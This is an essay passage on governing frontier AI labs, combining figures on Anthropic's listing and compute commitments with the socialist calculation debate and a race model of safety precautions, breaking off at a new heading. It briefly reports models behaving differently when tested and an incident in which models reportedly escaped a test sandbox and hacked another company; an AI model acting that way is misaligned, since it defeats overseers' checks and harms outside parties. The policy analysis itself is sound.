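# Governing profit-driven AI labs under uncertainty about safety

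## The question: who decides, for what purpose, and knowing how little

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are called labs because several began as research groups, but they are now businesses with customers, suppliers and investors. Each lab decides for itself what to build, how much to spend on it and when to release it. Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the models are or may become, and the available tests do not resolve the disagreement. The question for governance is whether a company should keep making these decisions alone, and for its owners' profit, while nobody knows how much harm may follow.

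Suppose a lab has just finished training a model. A rival will start selling a comparable one within weeks, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars are waiting for the model to earn money. The lab's safety team has tested it for a month. The model refused nearly all the dangerous requests the team tried, but it also did a few things nobody expected, and the team cannot tell whether a more patient attacker would get more out of it. Releasing the model may harm people who had no say in the decision, while waiting will lose the lab customers and may prevent no harm.

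Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came near this position in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. Its prospectus warned about its safety framework, the rules a lab publishes on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The shares opened at $111.50 on the day of the listing, about a third above the offer price of $83. That day the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of new systems and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. People who buy at such a price are counting on very large future profits.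 Nobody, presumably including Amodei, can know yet whether he would keep the promise if a decision put those profits at stake.

### Two decisions

An investment decision commits money to data centres, training runs or research before anyone knows the results. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Most of it will pay for computing power ("compute") and the infrastructure around it. Of the total, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and just under $450 billion before the end of 2030, according to onvista's *KI-Firma Anthropic mit Milliarden-Verlusten vor Börsengang* (2026). These commitments also shape what other companies build. Google's cloud business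 alone must plan for about $121.3 billion of Anthropic's future spending. Rival labs, meanwhile, set their own budgets without knowing or agreeing to Anthropic's plans, which an older literature on socialism calls atomistic investment.

A release decision makes a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the lab's own staff. Internal use counts because it is already extensive. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). A fault in a model that does this much of the work could pass into the lab's next systems before any customer sees it. Most harm to outsiders, though, comes with wider release, when strangers use the model for their own purposes.

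The earlier decision affects the later one because Anthropic must pay for computing power whether or not it sells the finished model. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes under these commitments over the next twelve months. It could still afford a pause of some months, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected roughly $79 billion more from the share sale. The later years look harder. Between the autumn of 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments come to well over $100 billion a year, which Anthropic can pay only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors keep supplying money. A rule that applies only at release therefore takes effect after much of the pressure to release has built up.

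### Autonomy, profit and external cost

Firm autonomy is a firm's right to make its own investment and release decisions without anyone else's permission. A firm that customers can sue or that the state taxes is still autonomous in this sense, provided it faces those consequences only after it acts. The profit objective is the practice of judging decisions by their return to the firm's owners. A firm can pursue it for years while losing money, as long as the owners expect larger returns later.

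A lab's freedom to make its own decisions and its pursuit of profit often go together, but they need not. A government can tell a state railway to earn a return and still require it to ask the ministry before it builds a line. OpenAI was the reverse case when it started in 2015 as a non-profit. It could choose its own research and had no owners to pay, and its founders thought this form would leave it "unencumbered by profit incentives", in a passage that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its survey of how AI companies govern themselves. A remedy can therefore change a lab's purpose without restricting its freedom, or the reverse.

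The combination is a public matter because of external costs, which are harms that fall on people other than those who make a decision and profit from it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. An AI lab's decisions might harm a hospital whose computers an attacker breaks into with a model's help, or a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraud that a model made cheap to run.

A little notation shows where the lab's interest and the general interest separate. Let V be what the lab's owners gain if it releases a model now instead of waiting, including the customers who would otherwise go to a rival. Let H be the expected harm to outsiders from releasing now, s the share of that harm for which the lab has to pay, and B the benefit that outsiders get from earlier access beyond what they pay for it. A lab with a profit objective releases when

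V − sH > 0,

whereas release is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

V + B − H > 0.

The left-hand sides differ by B − (1 − s)H, the net effect on outsiders. If the uncompensated harm exceeds the outside benefit, a lab that considers only profit will release some models it should have held back. If the benefit is larger, the lab will be too cautious. The second case is realistic because delay can also harm people, and that harm is as external to the company's accounts as the harm from a release. Amodei, in his message on the day of the listing, spoke of his father, who died of a disease that later became curable.

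### Risk and uncertainty

All of this treats H as a number that somebody could look up. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight explained why it may not be. He used "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, by calculation or from long records, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not. One of his examples of risk comes from the champagne trade. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst each year, but the proportion is so steady that the producer treats the loss as an ordinary cost and covers it in the price. If the same producer planted vines to supply a country where nobody yet drinks champagne, there would be no record to consult, and anyone insuring the venture would be guessing.

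Safety testing of AI models involves both risk and uncertainty. Suppose a lab draws 1,000 dangerous requests at random from the kind that users send, and the model refuses every one. The highest failure rate p compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p is about 0.3%. If users then send a million such requests a month, the lab should allow for as many as 3,000 failures a month. This is risk in Knight's sense, so the lab can plan for it.

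The calculation holds only if the requests after release resemble the ones in the test. Attackers search for requests that the testers missed, customers connect the model to tools that the testers did not have, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Some outcomes are also ones that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had broken out of a secure test environment during an evaluation and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Counting refusals could not have given a probability for that. The range of possible outcomes is extreme. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people.

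Some decision theorists reject Knight's distinction. Following Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), they hold that a rational person can always assign subjective probabilities to outcomes and act on them. A lab's managers can do this, but an outsider with the same evidence may arrive at odds a hundred times worse. With no record to correct either of them, they are left arguing about whose odds should count, and under firm autonomy the lab's do.

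Knight also argued that competition turns known risks into ordinary costs, so profit proper is what remains for those who take responsibility for the unknown. This is a respectable defence of leaving entrepreneurs alone, because they back their own judgment and pay for their mistakes. It is much weaker for a lab, whose investors can lose only what they put in, while people who never invested bear the rest of the loss. Whitehead argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that because so little is known about the nature of AI risks, company governance will not be enough to manage them without regulation and legislation. This answer assumes that regulators can act sensibly while knowing just as little.

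### Why labs with safety missions turned to investors

OpenAI soon changed its original form by adding a for-profit subsidiary to raise funds, with a cap on what investors could earn. In December 2024 its leaders proposed converting that subsidiary into a different kind of company, which they said was necessary to secure further investment. The underlying reason is the price of computing power. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, describes AI as a capital-intensive industry in which companies have to keep raising money to cover the rising costs of training and running their systems.

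Anthropic's accounts show how this works even at a lab whose sales are growing very fast. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. (Its net loss was about $104 billion, but that is a poor measure of the business because most of it came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes.) Spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the same months of 2025. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third, mainly because it had rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than capacity under its multi-year agreements.

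That price difference affects more than one quarter's results. A lab that waits to buy computing power until it knows how its latest model behaves pays more, while a lab that commits years ahead gets a lower rate but takes on a fixed bill that revenue from its future models will have to cover. OpenAI was also seeking capital in the autumn of 2026, when it was working on a funding round of around $30 billion. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) links that need to the company's infrastructure plans.

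Lévesque goes further and concludes that the leading AI companies all end up choosing money when it conflicts with their mission. The need for capital puts pressure on these decisions, but it does not by itself prove how each one comes out. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. But this is weak evidence of what the directors would do, because a company has good reason to put such a warning in a prospectus, if only to protect itself against later complaints.

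### Who controls the labs

Two of the five main labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people affected. In both, a body responsible for protecting a mission has power over the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that company's arrangement. OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the commercial company at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The other three labs are ordinary companies or parts of them. xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law until May 2024, when it gave up that status without announcing it. It later merged into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket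 company.

| Lab | Legal form, December 2026 | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | A trust elects four of the seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not listed | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's founders, through shares with extra votes |
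| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with ten times the normal votes |

Outside shareholders do not control any of the five labs. The separation is especially sharp at OpenAI, where a special class of share lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its whole 26% stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Investors therefore cannot push the labs towards early release mainly through votes. The pressure comes through the next funding round, the share price and the bills for computing power, and it affects both founders and mission bodies.

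### Four possible answers

One response is to let the labs keep their autonomy and profit objective but make them pay for the harm they cause, through liability, compulsory insurance or a tax. In the notation above, this raises s until the lab includes the harm to everyone else in its own calculation. Someone then has to estimate H, which is difficult for the reasons Knight gave.

Labs could also keep both and agree with one another or with governments on how fast to go. This shrinks V, because a lab that waits no longer loses its customers to a rival. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements, and each party gains if it alone breaks the agreement.

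A more intrusive approach changes the firm's purpose or who controls it, so that directors give weight to H even if the company never has to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried versions of this, and both still depend on investors who want a return.

The remaining possibility is to limit the labs' autonomy by requiring a regulator's permission, or to move the labs into public or social ownership. Someone outside the firm then compares V, B and H, and will face the same uncertainty as the lab, quite possibly with less information about the model.

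## The socialist dispute over separate investment decisions

In the 1930s socialist economists disagreed about whether the managers of publicly owned firms should decide for themselves what to build. They were already answering a more basic charge, made by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in 1920, that a socialist state could not make such decisions rationally at all. If the state owns every machine and every tonne of steel, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then cannot tell whether a railway is worth more than the houses they could have built with the same steel and labour. English-speaking economists encountered the argument in Pierson, Mises and colleagues' *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), edited by Friedrich Hayek. Hayek added that even if planners could in principle calculate the right prices, they could not in practice collect the data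 and solve the equations. According to Dahdah's *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (1987), most economists before the Second World War nevertheless thought the socialists had the stronger case, and the socialists themselves credited Oskar Lange with the refutation.

### Lange's market socialism

Lange was a Polish economist who had already sketched one form of market socialism with a colleague. Breit and Lange (1934), in *The Way to the Socialist Planned Economy*, proposed an economy of self-managed workers' cooperatives that anyone could join. The better-known model came two years later. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, and in a second part the following year, described an economy in which the public owns the firms while people choose their own jobs and spend their incomes as they like. Labour and consumer goods therefore have ordinary markets.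 Machines and raw materials do not, and a Central Planning Board supplies the missing prices by trial and error:

1. The board announces a price for every input, starting from whatever prices it has inherited.
2. Each plant manager treats these prices as fixed and chooses the combination of inputs that makes the average cost of production as low as possible.
3. The manager then sets output at the level where marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, equals the price of the product.
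4. At the end of the accounting period the board looks at what is left over. It raises the price of anything that ran short and lowers the price of anything in surplus.
5. Managers and consumers respond to the new prices, and the board repeats the process until the shortages and surpluses disappear.

Suppose a pair of shoes sells for 20. Making another pair would cost the factory 17 at an output of 900 pairs a day, 20 at 1,000 and 23 at 1,100. Under the rule, the manager should make 1,000. A private owner with no competitors might make fewer and charge more, which the rule forbids. The board does not have to solve Hayek's equations, because it only has to notice that leather has run out. Lange expected it to find the right prices in fewer attempts than a market needs, since it would see more of the economy than any single entrepreneur.

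For investment, by contrast, the board first decides how much of the economy's output should go into new capital, and pays the rest of the public firms' earnings to citizens as a "social dividend". It then sets the interest rate so that firms want to borrow exactly the amount available. The capital goes to firms whose managers think they can use it well enough to pay the interest. Lange also gave his marginal-cost rule to the managers of whole industries, such as a national coal trust, to use in deciding whether to build new plants or close old ones.

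| Decision | Who takes it in Lange's model | What guides the decision |
|---|---|---|
| What to buy, where to work | Households | Shop prices and wages |
| Which inputs to use, how much to produce | Plant managers | Lowest average cost; marginal cost equal to price |
| Whether to build or close plants | Industry managers | Marginal cost equal to price; the interest rate |
| Prices of inputs | The board | Shortages and surpluses |
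| Total investment | The board | Its own judgment |

The managers thus keep a good deal of autonomy, including most of the choice of what to build. They could even keep the profit objective. Lerner (1937), in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, pointed out that managers would end up obeying the marginal rule if the state simply told them to maximise their enterprise's profit, provided that competition was perfect, so that no enterprise could influence prices. Profit would then be a way of judging managers, and the public would receive the money. (Lange also wanted the board to count the social costs that private firms leave out of their accounts.)

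Abba Lerner, a British socialist, disagreed with Lange about total investment. Lange thought that consumers in a socialist society would have to give up their power to determine how fast capital accumulates, which they exercise in a market economy through saving. Lerner (1936), in a note on Lange's article, believed that the economy could invest until more capital added nothing to net output, and then stay there. Lange had dismissed this as unattainable because labour-saving techniques, population growth and newly found resources would always open up further uses for capital. Lerner answered that expected change instead makes investment less worthwhile, since a machine that will soon be obsolete has less time to earn its cost. Both assumed that managers, guided by prices, would divide that investment sensibly.

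### Dobb's objection

Maurice Dobb, a Marxist economist at Cambridge, denied this. He began his attack in the *Economic Journal* in 1933, before Lange's articles appeared, and continued it through the decade. Dobb (1955), in *On Economic Theory & Socialism*, reprinted three of his articles on the subject. His quarrel was not with markets as such. According to *On Socialist Planning*, he supported markets for consumer goods within a planned economy, as did his fellow British socialists G. D. H. Cole and Barbara Wootton. His objection concerned investment, and its steps are these:

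1. An investment is long-lived. A firm that has built a blast furnace cannot turn it back into money if it changes its mind.
2. The return on the furnace depends on what others are building at the same time. Rival furnaces will push down the price of iron, while new railways and shipyards will push it up.
3. Today's prices reflect present scarcity. A manager cannot learn from them what other managers intend to build.
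4. Managers who see the same prices and decide separately will therefore tend to err together, all expanding at once or all holding back.
5. Losses or shortages expose the error only after the resources are sunk.

Dobb concluded that a body able to see all the major investment plans together would avoid mistakes that managers deciding separately cannot avoid, however able they are. Because the argument doesn't depend on who owns the firms, it applies to Lange's managers as much as to capitalists. Dobb thought an economy that left these decisions to autonomous managers was hardly planned at all.

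Later socialists made the same point by distinguishing ex ante from ex post coordination. Ex ante coordination fits plans together before anyone commits money, whereas ex post coordination corrects them afterwards through prices, losses and closures. When firms make investment decisions separately, only ex post coordination is possible. Mandel (1986), a Belgian Marxist, defined planning as direct allocation ex ante and the market as its opposite.

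Pig farmers made the error Dobb described. The German economist Arthur Hanau showed in the 1920s that high pork prices led farmers to breed more pigs, which reached the market together many months later and brought the price down. Farmers then cut back together, and the price rose again. Each farmer had some reason to follow the current price, but it could not reflect the other farmers' decisions.

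### Three firms and one market

For example, three firms might notice the same unmet demand, which will bring in total revenue of 100. One plant costs 60 and could serve the whole demand. If only one firm builds, it makes a profit of 40. If two build, they split the revenue and each loses 10. If all three build, they spend 180 to bring in 100, and each loses about 27.

Closing the surplus plants does not bring the money back. Suppose running a plant costs 5, over and above the 60 for building it. A firm with sales of 33 will keep its plant open, because closing would save 5 and lose 33. Even bankruptcy may only pass the plant to a new owner who bought it cheaply. Excess capacity can last until the plants wear out, and "correction" is a rather flattering word for that wait. (The firms' losses overstate the social loss if competition lowers the price or if the extra plants produce something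 people want, since customers then gain part of what the owners lose.)

In *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), the Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished primary uncertainty, which comes from nature and from unpredictable changes in consumers' preferences, from secondary uncertainty, which arises because decision-makers cannot find out one another's plans. He judged secondary uncertainty to be quantitatively at least as important. The firms in the example face only secondary uncertainty, since each knows the demand and the cost of a plant exactly.

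One might expect sensible firms to foresee the problem and hold back. They do not escape it that way. Suppose each firm understands the whole situation but cannot observe the others, and builds with probability p. Firms are content to leave the matter to chance only if building pays nothing on average:

40(1 − p)² − 20p(1 − p) − 26.7p² = 0.

The three terms cover, in order, the cases in which neither rival builds, one does, and both do. The solution is p ≈ 0.475. Exactly one firm then builds only about 39% of the time. Two or three build about 46% of the time, and none builds about 14% of the time, which leaves the demand unmet. The firms' combined profit is zero on average, so the 40 that a single plant would have earned is entirely lost to duplicated plants and missed chances, and better forecasts of demand would not prevent this loss.

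G. B. Richardson, a British economist who was not a socialist, raised the same difficulty as an objection to the textbook theory of markets. In *Information and Investment* (1960), he argued that a profit opportunity everyone knows about and can exploit equally is an opportunity for nobody in particular. A firm needs some assurance that its rivals will not build too much and that its suppliers and customers will build enough to complement its own plant. Under perfect competition, it could have neither assurance. Richardson thought real firms get this assurance from features that textbooks treat as imperfections. Some firms have skills that others lack, expansion takes time, customers stay loyal, and companies sign long contracts or reach understandings with each other.

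This makes the example a less accurate description of ordinary business, where one of the three firms would probably be better placed than the others or would announce its plant first. But Richardson's account is awkward for defenders of competition, because in it separate investment works partly through arrangements that restrict competition.

In an economy like the one in Lange's model, Dobb's argument applies mainly to investments in different industries that are worth making only together. If a single coal trust decides on every new mine, it will not build three where one is enough, but it may still open one to supply a steelworks that the steel managers have decided not to build.

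### Were prices and entrepreneurs enough?

Lerner replied to Dobb in 1934, defending the price system as something socialists could take over from capitalism. Any economy, whoever owns it, has to compare what it makes with what it gives up. Lerner, as quoted by Dahdah, wanted no commodity produced "unless its importance is greater than that of the alternative that is sacrificed." Without prices that respond to consumers' choices, planners would have to substitute their own preferences for other people's. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish prices, but it mostly does not address the claim about investment. Prices in the three-plant example correctly show that a plant is worth building, since 100 is more than 60. They cannot show which firm should build it, or whether another firm has already decided to.

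In *The Fundamental Problems of a Socialist Economy Under Conditions of Change*, part of his book *Socialism*, Mises complained that socialists blame uncertainty on the "anarchy of production", when it is a necessary result of changing economic conditions. Tastes and techniques would change under any system, and somebody would have to guess how. In Koopmans's terms, Mises was describing primary uncertainty and Dobb secondary. A planning board can know how many coal mines it has approved, but not whether people will still want coal in twenty years.

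Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet Union, thought that Mandel had drawn the line between plan and market in the wrong place. In *Markets and Socialism*, Nove observed that advance planning is normal in capitalist economies. A manufacturer of truck bodies tries to anticipate the demand for trucks, on which its sales depend, and many goods are made to order. Nove was right that firms plan ahead, and contracts do coordinate a truck maker with its suppliers before either builds. But contracts seldom coordinate two truck makers with each other, so Dobb's argument still holds, though only for plans that no contract connects.

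Hayek raised a deeper objection in the essays he collected in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs does not exist in any one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who have it often could not write it down for a planner. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. A board that collected every firm's investment plans would still lack most of the knowledge behind them.

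Hayek also thought that competition produces knowledge that would not otherwise exist. Lange told managers to find the cheapest combination of inputs as though they could look it up, whereas Hayek thought firms discover the lowest possible cost by trying to undersell each other. On this view, the two surplus plants in the example can repay their cost of 120. If competition between three designs reveals a method that saves 15 a year, the savings cover that cost in eight years. The argument depends on the plants being different, since building three identical plants would show only that three were too many. It also requires the losses to fall mainly on those who chose to take part.

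*Knightian Uncertainty in Capitalism and Socialism* (Rallo Julián, Bagus and Alonso Neira, 2022), an essay in the same tradition, makes the stronger claim that profit-seeking entrepreneurs remove or greatly reduce uncertainty that people under socialism would face in full. Institutions can reduce uncertainty by spreading information, rewarding people who specialise in judging the unknown, and forming habits regular enough for others to predict. Capitalism offers potentially unlimited profits to those who judge well, while a planner's reward depends on someone else's arbitrary decision. It is also hard to tell whether a planner has dealt with uncertainty successfully.

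The incentive is real, but it works best on primary uncertainty. An entrepreneur profits by seeing a demand before others do, and often by keeping quiet about it, which leaves rivals knowing less about what is coming. Rallo Julián and colleagues also concede that shared beliefs can be wrong, in which case everyone makes the same systematic mistake. This is very close to Dobb's fear that separate firms will err together. If spreading information turns uncertainty into calculable risk, a published investment plan could in principle serve some of the same functions as a market institution.

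Wiseman (1953), in *Uncertainty, costs, and collectivist economic planning*, however, found a logical fallacy in the idea that a central information service could tell every socialist manager what the others were doing. Each manager wants to know the others' final plans before settling his own, but they cannot all decide last. They can all have the information only if an authority imposes the plans or the managers make them jointly. Dobb was willing to accept imposed plans. Wiseman expected joint planning among managers with a market to share to end in collusion.

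### Devine's negotiated coordination

Pat Devine, a British economist writing half a century after Dobb, tried to make joint planning public and democratic. Like Dobb, he opposed capitalism and market socialism for the same reason. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Participatory Planning Through Negotiated Coordination*, he distinguished two things that people usually call "the market". Market exchange is the buying and selling of what existing capacity produces. Market forces are the process that changes this capacity through investment and disinvestment decisions that are made separately and coordinated only afterwards. A bakery that sells bread from its existing ovens takes part in market exchange. Market forces are at work when three companies separately decide to build bakeries in the same town and one later closes.

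Devine wanted to keep market exchange but replace market forces with what he called negotiated coordination. The groups most affected by an investment would meet and agree on it before anyone spent the money. In the three-plant case, these might be the three firms, their workers, suppliers and customers, and the towns where a plant could stand. Using the firms' accounts and what each group knew from experience, they would settle on one plant and its location, by vote if they could not agree. The plant would then sell its output at a price as usual. Devine thought all citizens, not only producers, should have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them.

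Many market socialists wanted much less than this. They thought the public could own or direct capital while firms kept competing, and that socialising the general direction of investment was enough. Lange had his planning board set total investment. John Roemer, in a later model, had the state steer investment partly through interest rates. Nove expected several categories of producer to exist side by side, because economies of scale differ so much between industries. Elson, in *Market Socialism or Socialization of the Market*, agreed with Nove that a socialist economy needed prices but wanted to bring the price mechanism under social control. Devine thought that autonomous firms under any of these arrangements would still discover each other's plans too late. His socialist critics doubted that he could take investment out of the market without taking out nearly everything else.

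In *The Limits to Participatory Planning*, Geoffrey Hodgson (2004), a British economist sympathetic to some participatory democracy, pressed this doubt with the example of an engineering works that has to replace a lathe. The old model is no longer available, and the nearest one is similar except for a new electronic control. Hodgson asks whether buying it is market exchange, which the works could do alone, or investment, which it would have to take to a committee. By Devine's definition it looks like investment, but so would almost every replacement, because products and techniques are always changing. Hodgson's other examples are a couple who turn a room into a home office and a clerk who simplifies a filing system. Without a sharper rule, he argues, the committees could claim authority over practically all economic life.

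Devine and his co-author Fikret Adaman had answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing to large corporations. They argued that the distinction works in practice because headquarters decides on major investments and closures while the divisions handle minor ones. Hodgson replied by citing Robert Freeland's research on General Motors, the standard example of such a company. Its headquarters sometimes involved the divisions in decisions to win their consent to corporate policy, and at other times made both strategic and operating decisions itself. The boundary between the two levels was a constant source of conflict. Hodgson also argued that a company that draws the boundary badly may lose ground to one that draws it better, whereas an economy with a single system of committees has no comparable way to find out that the committees have taken on too much.

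Hodgson's lathe example counts against confining the market neatly to existing capacity, but it does not prove that nobody can single out the few investments that matter most. Tax authorities separate repairs from improvements every year, using thresholds, precedents and some litigation. A rule that sent only investments above some large sum to a coordination body would leave the decision about the lathe to the factory. Such a rule would be crude, since a cheap new process can change an industry more than an expensive replacement does. Hodgson himself says that rules about who may interfere in which decisions have to build up piecemeal through case law and statute.

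Hodgson's worry about autonomy is harder to answer with a threshold. In a market, two parties can make a deal without persuading everyone else that it is a good idea, so many people can make decisions independently. Hodgson wanted to protect people with unpopular plans. If an investment needs the agreement of all the groups it affects, a majority can block it merely because they dislike it or do not understand it. Somebody must also decide who counts as affected. The neighbour of the couple with the home office would see their car outside on two more days a week, and Hodgson thinks it absurd to give him a say in whether they buy a computer. Devine was more concerned with the people who live with the results of investments. He could fairly answer that workers also lack autonomy when their plant closes because three firms built where one was enough.

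Even readers who shared Devine's aims thought he had underestimated the work involved. The American Marxist David Laibman, whose comments P2P Foundation also reproduces, wondered whether participation should be maximised or kept to the right amount, and he feared endless meetings. He also noticed that Devine's scheme refers to variants of a plan for the whole economy, which some central body would have to draw up, so the scheme contained more hierarchy than Devine admitted. Hodgson thought Devine also expected too much of the meetings, because a committee cannot openly discuss tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to put it fully into words.

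Wiseman showed that leaving investment decisions to a manager and having an authority check them is an unstable arrangement. The true cost of an investment is the return on the best alternative the manager gave up, and nobody can observe what that alternative would have earned. An outsider can at least tell whether the manager's estimates are reasonable for a familiar product made by a familiar method, but has very little evidence for judging a large and novel investment, where the decision matters most. If the authority overrules the manager's forecast anyway, it becomes the investor, and someone would have to check its forecasts in turn.

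Wiseman preferred to have the managers of publicly owned firms pursue something close to maximum profit under detailed regulation, much like that which governments apply to private firms with market power. He thought this would probably distribute resources better than Lange's rule. It would leave most investment decisions separate, so the secondary uncertainty that Dobb had objected to would remain.

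## Competing labs and the case for coordinating their pace

Dobb argued that firms investing separately tend to make the same mistake at the same time and discover it only after spending the money. AI companies now invest separately on a large scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Anthropic's long-term spending commitments probably overlap with these plans, because its payments to a cloud company may fund a data centre the cloud company has also counted.

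Writers on AI races have mostly started from game theory rather than from Dobb, so applying his premises to data centres means inferring from the spending figures. Some of the premises fit much better than others.

### Dobb's premises and the data centres

Dobb's blast furnace could not be turned back into money. A data centre is a little more flexible. The building and its power connection last for decades, and although the chips lose most of their value within several years, a lab with too many can rent them to another lab. Renting works only if the other lab has not also bought too many, so it does not help when the whole industry has overbuilt. A lab cannot recover what it spends on a training run that produces a disappointing model.

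His claim that returns depend on what others are building holds strongly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei as saying that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that pays for a better model can expect to face a close competitor soon. Rivals also bid for the same chips and electricity.

Dobb's managers could not learn each other's plans from prices, but AI companies have other ways to find out. Listed companies tell investors what they intend to spend, Anthropic disclosed its commitments in its prospectus, and a cloud company sees its customers' orders before it builds. Google, for example, supplies computing power to a lab it competes with. The labs keep other things secret, including what they will train next, when they will release it and how much testing they are prepared to skip.

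There is no clear evidence yet that the companies have all overestimated demand. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter suggest a shortage of computing power, although a shortage now is a poor guide to 2029. If demand grows more slowly than they all expect, they will still have to pay their bills, and only losses and closures will correct the mistake.

Most of those losses would fall on shareholders and lenders, while customers would enjoy cheap computing for some years. A large enough collapse would also hurt people who had never invested in AI. Moving too fast for safety, by contrast, mainly hurts outsiders, and it could happen even if the industry had built the right number of data centres. Overbuilding can make this problem worse, since a lab with idle chips and fixed bills has more reason to release a model early, and cheap computing helps the least careful lab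 as much as the most careful. A public register of data-centre plans might prevent a glut, but it would give no lab a reason to spend longer on testing.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the pressure to move too fast in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, since its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

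A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but teams can win by cutting precautions when μ is small.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win taken from a rival is worth se to it. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the cost balance:

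se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

Teams take full precautions if the importance of skill (μ) is at least their enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and it increases with the importance of skill.

Information changes the outcome. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut precautions most, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

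| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information. The other comparisons have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when skill and enmity both matter little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

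A lab that learns that a rival is close behind may respond by testing less, so showing firms more of each other's plans could reduce safety. Dobb, however, wanted somebody to decide the plans together, not just publish them. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing to take more care than each would alone. The frontier labs are probably closest to the case in which capabilities are public, since outsiders rank their models within days of release. If the leader is only a few months ahead, Δ is small, and the leader can take little care without losing its lead.

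The model greatly simplifies how labs compete. Real labs sell many AI models, and several labs can make money at once, so losing one round need not be final. Some safety work also makes a product easier to sell, whereas in the model every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage. In the model, teams also know exactly how much danger they add by cutting precautions, which real labs do not know.

### Two labs and one prize

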